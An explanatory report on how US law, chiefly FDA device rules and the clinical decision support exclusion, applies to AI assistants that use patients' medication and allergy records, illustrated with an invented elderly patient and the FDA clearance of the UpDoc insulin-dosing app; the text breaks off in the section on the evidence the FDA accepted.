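# Rules and validation requirements for AI systems that use patients' medication and allergy records

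## What do medication and allergy records contain, and what does AI do with them?

An AI medication assistant is software that uses a patient's medication and allergy records for tasks such as summarising them for a nurse, checking them for conflicts, renewing a prescription or reminding the patient to take a tablet. The newest assistants use large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that produce answers in ordinary language, and can work as readily in a patient's home as in a clinic. No single law covers AI medication assistants, so the rules depend on what the maker says the assistant is for, who holds the records and who acts on the output. The assistant's output depends on the records, which are often incomplete or wrong.

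The patient in this example is an invented 78-year-old woman who lives at home, where a nurse visits her. She takes apixaban, which prevents blood clots; metformin, a tablet for type 2 diabetes; and basal insulin, a long-acting insulin that she injects. She also buys ibuprofen without a prescription. Her records list a penicillin allergy but describe no reaction.

### Three lists of the same medicines

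Information about which medicines a patient takes comes from three main sources. The doctor's electronic health record (EHR) is a clinical record that includes diagnoses, test results, notes, medicines and allergies. The dispensing record lists the medicines pharmacies have supplied, but not the clinical reasons or test results behind them. The third source is the patient, through what they tell a nurse or what the nurse finds in their kitchen cupboard.

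The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which supervises a trial of AI prescription renewals, calls the EHR a clinical narrative and the dispensing record a fill record. The difference matters for metformin because the kidneys clear the drug, so a prescriber needs a recent kidney test to judge whether the dose is still right. That test may be in the EHR but will not be in the dispensing record. The ibuprofen may appear in neither record, although it is probably the most urgent problem on her list. It is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a class the Utah office counts among the medicines that interact with apixaban, which already carries a risk of bleeding.

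*Discrepancies in prescribed medications as reported by patients* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) compared what about 750 Dutch patients said they were taking with the records of their family doctor and pharmacy. The patients were aged 60 or over and on long-term treatment with several medicines. Practice nurses visited them at home and recorded their accounts without looking at the practice's own list. There was at least one mismatch for 72% of patients, and a mismatch for about 22% of all the prescribed medicines. A third of the mismatches were differences in dose, and almost as many were medicines that only the patient had mentioned.

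A mismatch is not necessarily dangerous, since the study counted any difference in name, dose or frequency for medicines with a fixed schedule. The data are from 2010 to 2012, but the researchers see little reason to think that matters have improved much, because the shared Dutch system for prescribing and dispensing data is still under development. A more recent Spanish study, *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department* (2024), found that the electronic prescription record matched what patients used in only 35.5% of cases.

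Mismatches are most common among medicines that patients take as needed. In the Dutch study, 38% of these had a mismatch, against 15.5% of medicines with a fixed schedule, even though the researchers checked only the names of the as-needed ones. They suggest that patients gradually adjust such medicines to suit themselves without telling the doctor or pharmacist. Mismatches were somewhat less common than average for diabetes medicines but more common for injections, at 37.5%. This woman's insulin belongs to both groups.

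### What an allergy entry should hold

NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, said in 2014 that allergy records should contain at least the name of the drug, the signs, symptoms and severity of the reaction, and the date it happened. HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, the data standard that health software uses to exchange such entries, has separate fields for the substance, the reaction, its severity and the date of the last occurrence. It also has fields that go beyond NICE's minimum. One records the certainty of the entry, which can be unconfirmed, presumed, confirmed, refuted or entered in error, and another records "criticality", an estimate of how much harm a future reaction could do.

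An entry only has to identify the patient, so "penicillin" with no further detail is valid data. HL7 also advises setting criticality to "low risk" by default when no information points to a higher risk. An AI system could therefore receive the invented patient's entry marked "low risk" only because nobody recorded her reaction.

Allergy records often lack important details. Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, examined the allergy records of 223 patients in Madrid and found the severity of the reaction unknown in more than 90% of them, in both the hospital and primary-care systems. The two systems' records also differed. Only the hospital had an allergy on record for 94 patients, and only primary care did for 36. Of the 88 patients with entries in both, 12 had entirely different allergies in each. Reaction dates are often missing too.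 *Delabelling beta-lactam allergy* (2024), a study of patients with recorded allergies to penicillins and related antibiotics, found no reaction date in 71% of the electronic records.

Many entries under "allergy" do not describe allergies. In *Accurately describing drug allergies and adverse drug reactions*, Kehoe, Stiles and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of Australian and New Zealand experts to agree on definitions. They define a drug allergy as an adverse reaction produced by the immune system, and a drug intolerance as an unwanted effect of the drug's ordinary pharmacology that can occur at low or usual doses and returns when the patient takes the drug again. A rash with facial swelling soon after taking a tablet suggests allergy. An upset stomach alone makes allergy less likely, according to NICE, which says records should keep allergies separate from other adverse reactions. Clinicians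 often confuse allergies with intolerances. In an Australian study cited by Kehoe and colleagues, health professionals given written scenarios recorded 54.9% of obvious intolerances as allergies. The "allergy" label also doesn't show how dangerous a reaction is, and HL7 warns software designers not to use it that way.

### How many penicillin allergies are real?

About 13% of people in the United States have a penicillin allergy label, compared with 6–8% of adults registered with a family doctor in England and 2% of people in the Netherlands (Porter, Roleston and colleagues, 2026, *Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom*). Most of these labels are wrong. The best recent evidence comes from ALABAMA, a British randomised trial of patients from 51 general practices (Sandoe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, *Penicillin allergy assessment pathway versus usual clinical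 care for primary care patients*). Clinicians tested 365 people with a recorded penicillin allergy, mostly by giving them a penicillin under supervision, and 335 of them (92%) tested negative. A label can be wrong because a doctor mistook a rash caused by the infection for a reaction to the drug, because someone recorded a side effect as an allergy, or because a true allergy faded with time.

That 92% does not apply directly to the invented patient. The trial excluded anyone whose history suggested anaphylaxis (a sudden, life-threatening reaction) or a serious skin reaction, and her record contains no history, so we can't tell whether she would have qualified. Other studies give lower figures. *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling of patients* (Nürnberg, Denkinger and colleagues, 2025) pooled 42 hospital studies in which staff removed the label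 from 80% of 6,269 patients. That total includes people who joined a study but were never tested. In *Delabelling beta-lactam allergy*, 61 of the 232 patients whose first reaction an allergist could grade were truly allergic. In *PEN-DEL* (2026), a project with older hospital patients, staff removed the label from 24 people, one of whom then developed a delayed, itchy rash and had the label put back.

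An assistant that treats every penicillin allergy label as fact will therefore usually be wrong, but ignoring the labels would occasionally put a patient in danger. If an entry leaves the reaction blank, the assistant should ask the patient or her doctor what happened. Records are not always corrected after a negative allergy test. Twelve months into the ALABAMA trial, 14 of the 335 patients who had tested negative still had the allergy on file, although the trial team had written to their doctors asking for a correction.

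A missing entry can do more harm than a wrong one. Bakor and Ramírez describe a patient in Madrid who went into anaphylactic shock after staff gave them amoxicillin, a penicillin. The patient was known to be allergic, but the allergy was not in the electronic record, so no alert appeared.

### Comparing the lists, by rule and by language model

Medication reconciliation means comparing a patient's medication lists from several sources and resolving the differences. *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on discrepancies* (2025) describes it as a formal review that health professionals do whenever a patient moves between care settings, such as when leaving hospital. *Nurse-led medication management as a critical component of transitional care* (2024) notes that nurses commonly compare the lists. Software can line up the lists and mark where they differ. Resolving a difference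 is harder because someone has to find out whether the patient stopped a medicine, never started it or takes half the dose.

A drug-allergy check is narrower. It compares a prescribed medicine with the patient's recorded allergies and warns of a conflict. Suppose a doctor prescribes amoxicillin for the invented patient. The software identifies amoxicillin as a penicillin, finds "penicillin" on her allergy list and shows a warning. Her ibuprofen would pass this check because she has no allergy to it. The danger with ibuprofen is an interaction between two drugs, which HL7 keeps out of the allergy entry because it could affect anyone who takes both. Catching that interaction requires a separate check, which works only if someone has put the ibuprofen on her medication list.

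Checkers of this kind follow fixed rules that medical experts write, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2024) explains, whereas newer machine-learning systems learn patterns from large amounts of data. A rule-based checker gives the same answer for the same entries, and an engineer can trace a warning back to the rule behind it. However, it depends on entries being in the right fields. Bakor and Ramírez found five patients whose allergy appeared only in the free text of clinical notes, where a checker may miss it. Such checkers also produce many warnings of little value, and clinicians override a large share of them. Incorrect penicillin allergy labels presumably add to these warnings.

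An LLM can read the notes and, from a letter that mentions "came out in hives on amoxicillin years ago", identify an allergy that no one entered in the allergy list. It can also explain the problem to the patient in plain words. But it is less predictable than the checker. It may give different wording or a different answer when run again on the same records, and there is no written rule to inspect afterwards. It can also leave out a medicine or add one that is not in the records, and researchers now measure how often that happens. A developer can combine the two methods, using the LLM to extract medicines and allergies from text and a fixed rule to compare them. The comparison is then predictable, but any extraction error carries over into it.

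### What changes at home

In a hospital, a pharmacist or nurse usually checks a prescription before the patient receives the medicine. At home, patients take their medicines themselves, often on the orders of several prescribers who do not share a record, and they can also buy non-prescription medicines at any pharmacy. In the Dutch study, 457 of the 751 patients (61%) used at least one non-prescription medicine. Only nine took an anti-inflammatory of the ibuprofen type by mouth, so the invented patient's combination is not typical, but a check of prescriptions alone would miss cases like hers. *Medication Reconciliation as Part of Admission Management* (2024) found that the medication histories hospitals took on admission also often omitted non-prescription products.

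*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2023), a study of a service that provides hospital care in patients' homes, reported discrepancies in almost half of the patients, but staff found that being in the home gave them more reliable information. A visiting nurse can see a packet of ibuprofen, for example, while an AI assistant on a phone has to ask about it and rely on the answer.

### Six tasks and their intended use

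An assistant could do six different things for this woman:

1. remind her to take a medicine at the time her prescriber chose;
2. summarise her records;
3. warn the nurse of a conflict, such as ibuprofen with apixaban;
4. warn her directly of the same conflict;
5. tell her the next insulin dose;
6. renew a prescription.

The same LLM might perform all six, but some leave much more room to correct mistakes than others. A nurse who receives a mistaken warning can check it against the records and the patient. If the assistant tells the woman to take too much insulin, she may inject it within minutes, and her blood sugar can fall dangerously low before anyone else knows.

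The law separates these tasks largely by intended use, which is what the maker says or shows a product is for. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, defines it as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements can show that intent, as can the product's design or the circumstances in which they distribute it. If a company sold an app as a reminder service but included a screen that turns blood-sugar readings into insulin doses, the design would be evidence of a second intended use.

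Intended use matters most for medical device law, but other kinds of law can apply to an assistant at the same time. The Congressional Research Service identified four federal health agencies active on AI in 2024, each with its own field, while the states license doctors, nurses and pharmacists.

| Kind of law | Question | Main US authority |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device | Does the intended use make the software a device, and what must the maker then show? | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
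| Privacy | Who may see, use and pass on the patient's records? | Office for Civil Rights |
| Record software | What must an EHR system be able to record, exchange and explain? | Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology |
| Care provider | What must a home-care agency do about its patients' medicines, whatever software it uses? | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services |
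| Professional licensing | Who may take a decision about treatment, such as renewing a prescription? | State licensing authorities |

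## When does US law treat such an assistant as a medical device?

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless Congress has excluded that kind of software. The test applies to each function separately, so an assistant can have some functions that are devices and others that are not.

For some low-risk device functions, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, which means it chooses not to apply requirements that the law would let it apply. This gives makers less security than a statutory exclusion would, because the FDA can change its policy more easily than Congress can change a statute. Makers of devices that the FDA does oversee must register with the agency, run a quality system and report deaths and serious injuries, according to the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022). Most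 medium-risk devices also need a submission to the FDA before they go on sale.

### What Congress excluded

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 520(o)(1) lists five exclusions, lettered A to E, and appears in govinfo's edition of the US Code (*Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*).

Exclusion A covers software for the administrative support of a health care facility, such as billing, appointment scheduling and stock control. Software that books the nurse's visits falls under this exclusion. Exclusion B covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Few functions that deal with prescribed medicines could meet that condition.

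Exclusion C is for electronic patient records that do the work of a paper chart. Software may store, transfer, convert or display them on three conditions:

- health professionals, or people they supervise, created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records;
- the records are part of health information technology with federal certification;
- the software is not meant to interpret or analyse the records for diagnosis or treatment.

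Displaying the invented patient's medication list to her nurse would satisfy the third condition, but pointing out that two medicines on the list interact would not. Exclusion D applies a similar rule to laboratory results and data from other devices, so software may display her latest kidney test but not interpret it.

An AI medication assistant usually analyses the records, so its maker must normally rely on exclusion E, which covers clinical decision support. This is software that gives information or recommendations to inform decisions about a patient's care.

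The FDA can regulate software that falls under exclusions C, D or E if it finds that using the software would probably have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish its reasons and evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. To make that finding, it must consider how likely and severe the harm would be if the software failed, and whether a health professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice. The exclusions also do not cover software that meets the legal criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device.

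### The four criteria for clinical decision support

A function must meet four criteria to qualify for exclusion E. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance does not bind the FDA or software makers, but it is the best evidence of which products the FDA will pursue.

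Under **Criterion 1**, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as ordinary medical information but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. An assistant that reads one glucose result in a patient's record could therefore meet the criterion, but one that analyses the monitor's readings could not. The agency accepts that there is a continuum between a single result and a pattern.

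This criterion could cause a problem in home care. The FDA counts a picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if nobody took it for that purpose. Read literally, this would include a photograph of the ibuprofen packet in the patient's cupboard. The agency's examples are scans, skin and tissue, so it probably did not mean to include packaging, but a cautious maker could ask the nurse to type the drug's name instead of photographing the packet.

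**Criterion 2: medical information.** The software must display, analyse or print medical information about the patient, such as test results, symptoms and discharge summaries, or general medical information, such as clinical guidelines and approved drug labelling. The FDA expects general information to be accurate, independently verified and supported by evidence. A warning based on the approved labelling for apixaban should easily meet this standard. An LLM that answers from its training data, without an identifiable source, would be harder to defend.

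**Criterion 3: recommendations to a health care professional.** The FDA's definition of a professional includes registered nurses, licensed practical nurses, pharmacists and others whom a state licenses, registers or certifies to provide care. The visiting nurse qualifies, but a paid companion without such a credential would not. The software may inform or influence the nurse's judgement but may not replace or direct it. For example, it may list treatment options, and even rank them, but may not give a specific instruction about treatment.

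The FDA lists drug-drug interaction and drug-allergy notifications among the functions that meet this criterion, along with notices arising from medication reconciliation and summaries of patient data. The interaction and allergy alerts it describes combine information about the patient with current approved labelling or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. Telling the nurse that amoxicillin conflicts with a recorded penicillin allergy, or that ibuprofen interacts with apixaban, fits this description.

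**Criterion 4** requires that the professional, here the nurse, be able to independently review the reasons for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when making a decision about the patient. This criterion is the hardest for an LLM to meet.

### What the nurse needs to see

The FDA recommends that makers state what the software is for and which patients it suits, identify the data it uses, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and note any missing data. For interaction alerts, the agency suggests a direct link to a trusted source such as DailyMed, a database of drug labelling. To avoid overloading the user, it recommends putting the information that matters most for the decision first. Makers can choose another approach if it lets the professional review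 the basis of the advice.

For the invented patient, a warning that read only "allergy conflict" would not be enough. A better warning would identify amoxicillin as a penicillin, show the allergy entry and state that nobody recorded the reaction. The nurse could then ask what happened when the patient last took penicillin.

One of the FDA's examples suggests how an LLM might count as a device. It describes software that reads a patient's records after a mammogram and lists follow-up options for a professional. The maker trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and supplied summary performance figures. The FDA still classes the software as a device because the professional cannot tell which information the software took from the record, whether the maker tested it on independent data, or which variables drove the recommendation.

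An LLM's explanation, however convincing, does not prove how the model reached its answer. The nurse can check every step if the LLM only extracts the entries, a fixed rule compares them, and the software shows her the original sentence beside each entry.

The guidance gives makers little help with this. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, calls the guidance silent on AI. This slightly exaggerates, because the FDA includes "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a maker might have to describe. But Covington is right that the agency does not explain how a product built on generative AI could meet the criteria. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on regulating generative AI devices.

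### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning behind its recommendations. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on suggestions from an automated system. A nurse might follow a mistaken warning, or overlook a real danger because no warning appeared. The FDA believes urgency makes both errors more likely.

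*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, Cooley, points out that the FDA supports this concern with a single paper, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. That one paper is thin support for a rule that decides the legal status of many products. However, the rule also has a basis in the statute, which requires that the professional be able to review the recommendation, and review takes time.

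The agency does not define "time-critical", so makers have to work from its examples. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can escape enforcement, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Two examples about digoxin, a heart medicine, are closer to the work of a medication assistant. Software that alerts a professional to low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can be excluded from the device definition, but software that judges whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is a device.

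By this standard, an ordinary warning about ibuprofen and apixaban should not be time-critical when the nurse receives it on a routine visit, because she has time to read the source, question the patient and ring the prescriber. If the assistant instead analysed the patient's symptoms and raised an alarm about possible internal bleeding, it would resemble the alarms for life-threatening conditions that the FDA lists as examples of devices.

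### A single recommendation

The 2022 version of the guidance required software to offer a list of options, because the FDA read the plural "recommendations" in the statute as excluding a single specific output. Covington explains that this was difficult to apply when only one treatment was suitable, because developers seemed to need to include alternatives that no clinician should choose.

The FDA now says it will use enforcement discretion when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic for a professional to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The software would not qualify if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, because it would fail the first criterion.

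The FDA still holds that a specific output fails the third criterion, so it considers software that gives a single recommendation to be a device. The maker therefore depends on the FDA continuing not to enforce the rules. Cooley describes such software as potentially "non-device", which goes further than the FDA's text.

The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate," and Covington notes that developers have no stated method for deciding when only one option qualifies. That decision could be difficult in the invented patient's case. If an assistant treats her penicillin allergy as fact, it may rule out every penicillin and conclude that one antibiotic remains, even though several may be suitable if her allergy label is wrong. The same assistant might present stopping ibuprofen to the nurse as the only appropriate course, while her doctor would want to compare other ways of treating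 the pain. A maker can avoid much of this doubt by giving the professional a short list of options with reasons.

Lawyers have also questioned how the FDA made the change. The agency published the guidance without first inviting comments, and the document's revision history refers to "Level 2" procedures, which do not require prior consultation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) argues that the size of the changes and public statements by FDA Commissioner Marty Makary suggest the guidance belongs in Level 1. The FDA must invite comments before issuing Level 1 guidance unless it decides that doing so is not feasible or appropriate.

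Opponents might therefore be able to challenge the guidance in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make policy. But Arnold & Porter also offers a simpler explanation, that the FDA did not consider the revisions a major change. The text partly supports that view, since the agency kept its interpretation of the statute and added an exception to enforcement. Anyone can still comment on the guidance, but the FDA may not act on comments until it next revises the document.

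### The same warning on two screens

Suppose the doctor prescribes amoxicillin and the assistant produces this message: "Amoxicillin is a penicillin. The record lists a penicillin allergy, with no reaction described." The function can qualify for exclusion E if the maker intends the message for the nurse and she can check its basis. It cannot qualify if the maker intends the message for the patient or the patient's daughter, even if the software, data and wording are the same.

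The statute limits exclusion E to recommendations for a health care professional. The FDA therefore treats a function as a device if it supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers, including family carers.

The distinction has a practical purpose. The nurse can check the notes, ask about the old reaction and discuss another antibiotic with the doctor. The patient may just refuse the amoxicillin, even though it may be the best treatment and she may not be allergic to it. But she is at home between visits and may be the only person who can act before the next tablet. If regulation discourages makers from warning patients, some patients will not be warned.

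Covington reports that the FDA's pre-2022 drafts of the guidance proposed enforcement discretion for some patient decision support, but the final version left it out. The 2026 revision did not restore it.

If a nurse on a home visit shows the patient a warning on her tablet, that alone should not change the software's status, because the maker still intends it for the nurse. But if the maker adds a patient login that displays the same warnings, that is a second function for a different user, and it needs its own legal basis.

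### What an app can tell the patient

Even when a patient-facing function is a device, the FDA's policy on device software and mobile apps allows the agency not to enforce device requirements if the function helps patients manage their own condition without suggesting specific treatment. The agency planned to revise the policy in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, but its web page still listed the September 2022 version on 9 September. Makers may want to check for a newer version before relying on the details below.

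Medication reminders are the clearest case. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for its product category of reminders that follow "pre-determined medication dosing schedules", or for apps that track medicines and send reminders the user sets up. This policy covers a reminder such as "Time for your evening apixaban". A reminder could probably also repeat the insulin dose that the prescriber had already set. An app that told a patient to skip her metformin because she felt unwell would go beyond reminding, because it would be changing her treatment.

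The policy also covers software that gives patients or caregivers a report on drug interactions, side effects and active ingredients, based on details such as age, diagnosis and current medicines. A separate entry covers interactions between herbs and drugs, and both entries also appear on the FDA's web list of examples. A maker could rely on this policy for an assistant that tells the patient that taking ibuprofen with apixaban raises her risk of bleeding.

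However, the wording of the warning could change its status. In the same policy, the FDA says it oversees software that analyses a patient's own information and gives her treatment recommendations. "Stop taking ibuprofen" looks like such a recommendation. "Speak to your nurse or pharmacist before taking more" is less clear, but it is probably closer to what the FDA permits, because the agency already allows symptom checklists that list possible conditions and advise people when to consult a professional.

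It is also unclear whether an alert the patient did not request counts as a "report." A report she opens and reads fits the FDA's wording better than a message that interrupts her as she records a dose, but the policy does not address this difference for interaction warnings.

The regulatory status of allergy warnings for patients is even less certain. The FDA mentions drug-allergy alerts when describing software for professionals, but its examples of enforcement discretion for patient software include drug interactions and not allergies. The examples are not exhaustive, so a maker could argue that an allergy warning poses a similarly low risk. But a warning based on an incorrect penicillin allergy label could lead a patient to refuse the antibiotic she needs, and an app that finds no conflict could falsely reassure her if her record omits a real allergy.

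Different guidance may apply if a drug company supplies the app. *FDA finalizes guidance on prescription drug apps*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA has set out how drug companies can develop, distribute and label apps for use with their medicines. The examples include dose reminders.

### Why "wellness" is not a way round the rules

In January 2026 the FDA also revised its guidance on general wellness products, mainly to give makers of wearable devices more freedom. For example, a wellness product may now estimate blood pressure from a wrist sensor under certain conditions. But it must not be for treating disease, and its outputs must not prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management, as Arnold & Porter explains.

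Few medication assistants would therefore qualify as wellness products. A watch that reports how long the patient slept could qualify. An app that used her sleep or blood pressure to suggest a change in her medicines could not, whatever its maker called it. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that references to disease in a product's claims can also bring the product under FDA oversight. Reminders for apixaban are acceptable because of the policy on mobile apps, and a "wellness" label makes no difference.

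### One assistant, several functions

Under section 520(o)(2), the FDA may not regulate a function excluded from the device definition merely because it is in the same product as a device function. When assessing the device function, however, the agency may consider how the excluded function affects it.

An assistant might summarise a patient's records for a nurse and also calculate the patient's insulin doses. The summary function on its own might be excluded from the definition of a medical device. But if the insulin calculator takes the current dose from the summary, a mistake in the summary could cause an overdose, and the FDA could examine that risk when it reviews the calculator.

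LLMs make such boundaries harder to maintain because a patient can ask a conversational assistant anything, whereas a conventional app tends to give each function its own screen. A patient might ask an assistant sold for reminders, "Should I take less insulin tonight?" and the assistant might answer with a dose. A maker that wants to offer only reminders should therefore restrict what the assistant can answer and test that the restrictions work. A disclaimer would offer little protection if the assistant regularly gave doses.

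Under device law, whoever sets a product's specifications is generally responsible for it. The FDA does not treat an app store as the manufacturer of the apps it distributes, or a phone company as the manufacturer of a medical app merely because the app runs on its phones. It also makes an exception for licensed practitioners who create or alter an app solely for use in their own practice. A doctor could use this exception for an assistant built for her own patients, but not if she promoted it to other practices. It is less clear whether a home-care agency could use the exception, because it is written for practitioners.

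A maker who is unsure whether a product is a medical device can ask the FDA for a written view through the 513(g) process. The maker pays a fee and describes the software, its purpose and any proposed promotional material, and the FDA generally replies within 60 days. The reply is confidential, so it does not help other developers with the same question.

### How the six tasks compare

One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin from her food, blood glucose and expected activity, and also handles adjustments to basal insulin. The FDA considers it a device because the user is a patient and the decision is time-critical. If the software sent the dose to a nurse instead, the decision would still be time-critical. The FDA also regulates UpDoc, a product that tells patients their insulin dose, as a device.

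The status of prescription renewal is much less certain. If the assistant gathers the relevant records and suggests a renewal for a doctor to consider, it resembles decision support and might qualify for exclusion E. If it gives only a single recommendation to renew, it might instead need the FDA's new enforcement discretion. An assistant that renews the prescription itself would fall outside exclusion E, because no professional reviews its reasoning and the software seems to replace clinical judgement. A maker could plausibly call passing a renewal request to the doctor an administrative task, but that label is much less plausible for deciding whether the patient should continue the medicine. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance does not address AI-generated renewals.

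The table applies to an assistant that does only the task described. "Doubt" refers to the assistant's status under federal device law, not to how well it performs the task.

| Task | Likely status | Reason | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind her to take a medicine | Device under enforcement discretion | It follows a schedule that her prescriber has already set | Low |
| Summarise her records for the nurse | Not a device | The FDA lists patient summaries as decision support, but the nurse must be able to check the content | Low for a summary with links to the original entries; moderate for an LLM summary without them |
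| Warn the nurse of a conflict | Not a device | The FDA names interaction and allergy alerts, provided the nurse can review their basis | Low for a checker with fixed rules; moderate for an LLM |
| Warn her directly of the same conflict | Device, probably under enforcement discretion | The policy covers interaction reports for patients but not specific treatment advice | Moderate for ibuprofen with apixaban; high for an allergy warning |
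| Tell her the next insulin dose | Device that the FDA oversees | It gives a patient a specific treatment instruction, and the FDA has a closely similar example | Very low |
| Renew a prescription | Probably a device if the assistant decides; possibly excluded if it only advises a doctor | A decision without professional review falls outside exclusion E | High, because the guidance does not address it |

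## What did the FDA require of software that tells patients their insulin dose?

An app that tells the invented patient how much insulin to inject is a device, and the exclusion for decision support software doesn't cover it. On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients can talk to it by voice or text, and its maker, also called UpDoc, describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing LLMs. A conventional program calculates the dose, following a plan a clinician has set. The FDA reviewed software testing and studies of whether people could use the app safely, but did not require a clinical trial.

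### The 510(k) route

UpDoc reached the market through 510(k) clearance, the usual route for medium-risk devices. The maker chooses a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new product is substantially equivalent to it. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA therefore does not necessarily ask for proof that patients do better with the new product.

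The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists the predicate as d-Nav, an insulin-dosing app that the agency cleared in February 2019. d-Nav's clearance documents, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, show that the app could already change a patient's dose without the prescriber approving each change. d-Nav's own predicate, My Insulin Doser, ran on a website, a PC or a Palm Pilot. The FDA had therefore accepted the basic idea of software that gives patients their next insulin dose by the time UpDoc applied, and UpDoc's main novelty was that it did this through conversation.

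All three products have the code NDC, for drug dose calculators. The FDA places that code under a regulation for "predictive pulmonary-function value calculators", which calculate normal lung-function values from equations. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that this regulation is very short and lacks the detailed controls the FDA writes for many newer types of device.

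Some insulin calculators fall under a different regulation. In 2023 the FDA cleared Welldoc's BlueStar under one for calculators that use continuous glucose monitor readings, and BlueStar's database entry lists two clinical trials. UpDoc can also receive readings from such a monitor. One comparison cannot show that the category determined the evidence, but a developer should settle the category early.

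### Keeping the conversation apart from the dose

A trained clinician sets up each patient's plan in a web portal. The plan includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose range and the rule for adjusting the dose. It also covers how the app should respond to non-emergency high or low readings and related symptoms. UpDoc is available only on prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

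The patient then uses a phone app to record her glucose readings, meals, symptoms and whether she took her insulin. She can type these details or tell them to a conversational agent by voice or chat, and a connected meter can send the readings automatically. Software in the cloud calculates the dose from this information and the clinician's plan. The calculation is deterministic, so the same plan and data always produce the same dose.

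According to UpDoc's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, if the plan covers a patient's symptom, the app may either change the dose or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. The app always locks if the plan does not cover the symptom. It can also tell a patient with low blood sugar to eat something sweet.

| Feature | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Keypad or linked glucose meter | Keypad, voice, chat or connected device |
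| Largest single change | 20%, or just under 30% for increases in some plans | 20% by default, but the clinician can set a different limit |
| Dose increases | At most once a week | Every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin |
| Dose decreases | Daily if needed | Daily if needed, with clinician review after repeated decreases |
| Symptoms | Not an input | Can change the dose or lock the app |

UpDoc adds some protections but gives the clinician more freedom than d-Nav did. Its 20% limit is only a default, so a badly chosen plan could produce bad doses even if the software worked perfectly. The app manages only insulin, and its cleared use doesn't include detecting that the invented patient takes ibuprofen with apixaban.

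### One dose adjustment, step by step

The numbers and rule in this example are invented, not UpDoc's, and are not medical advice. Suppose the patient injects 20 units of basal insulin each evening. Her doctor sets a maximum dose of 30 units and a target of 80–130 mg/dL for her glucose before breakfast. Every three days, the program averages her last three morning readings. It raises her dose by 2 units if the average is above 130, she has taken all her insulin, and she has no symptoms.

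| Stage | Who or what does it | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Set the plan | Her doctor | Target 80–130 mg/dL, steps of 2 units, maximum 30 units |
| Collect the data | Conversational agent | Readings of 142, 151 and 148; no missed doses; no symptoms |
| Calculate the dose | Deterministic program | The average is 147, so 20 units becomes 22 |
| Check the limits | Deterministic program | The increase is 10%, below the 20% limit, and 22 is below 30 |
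| Tell the patient | Conversational agent | "Take 22 units this evening" |

The agent can cause a wrong dose even though it doesn't decide whether the patient needs 20 units or 22. Suppose her true readings are 115, 126 and 128, which average 123 and require no dose change. If the agent mistakes "one fifteen" for "one fifty", the average rises to about 135 and the program adds 2 units because of the wrong reading, not an arithmetic error.

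A missed symptom could be worse. If a patient says she feels "a bit wobbly" before breakfast, she may have low blood sugar, and if the agent ignores the remark, the program could still increase her insulin. UpDoc states that its product does not interpret or diagnose symptoms, but something has to turn the patient's own words into an entry the program recognises. Innolitics likewise considers the main risk to be that the model extracts the wrong facts or sends them to the wrong place, since it does not invent the dose.

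The agent could also give the patient a different dose from the one the program calculated. A developer can reduce both risks by asking the patient to confirm each reading on screen and by displaying the dose directly from the program.

### The evidence the FDA accepted

UpDoc reported that it had done no clinical testing, and the FDA entered "Not applicable" under clinical studies. The evidence came from four other kinds of work.

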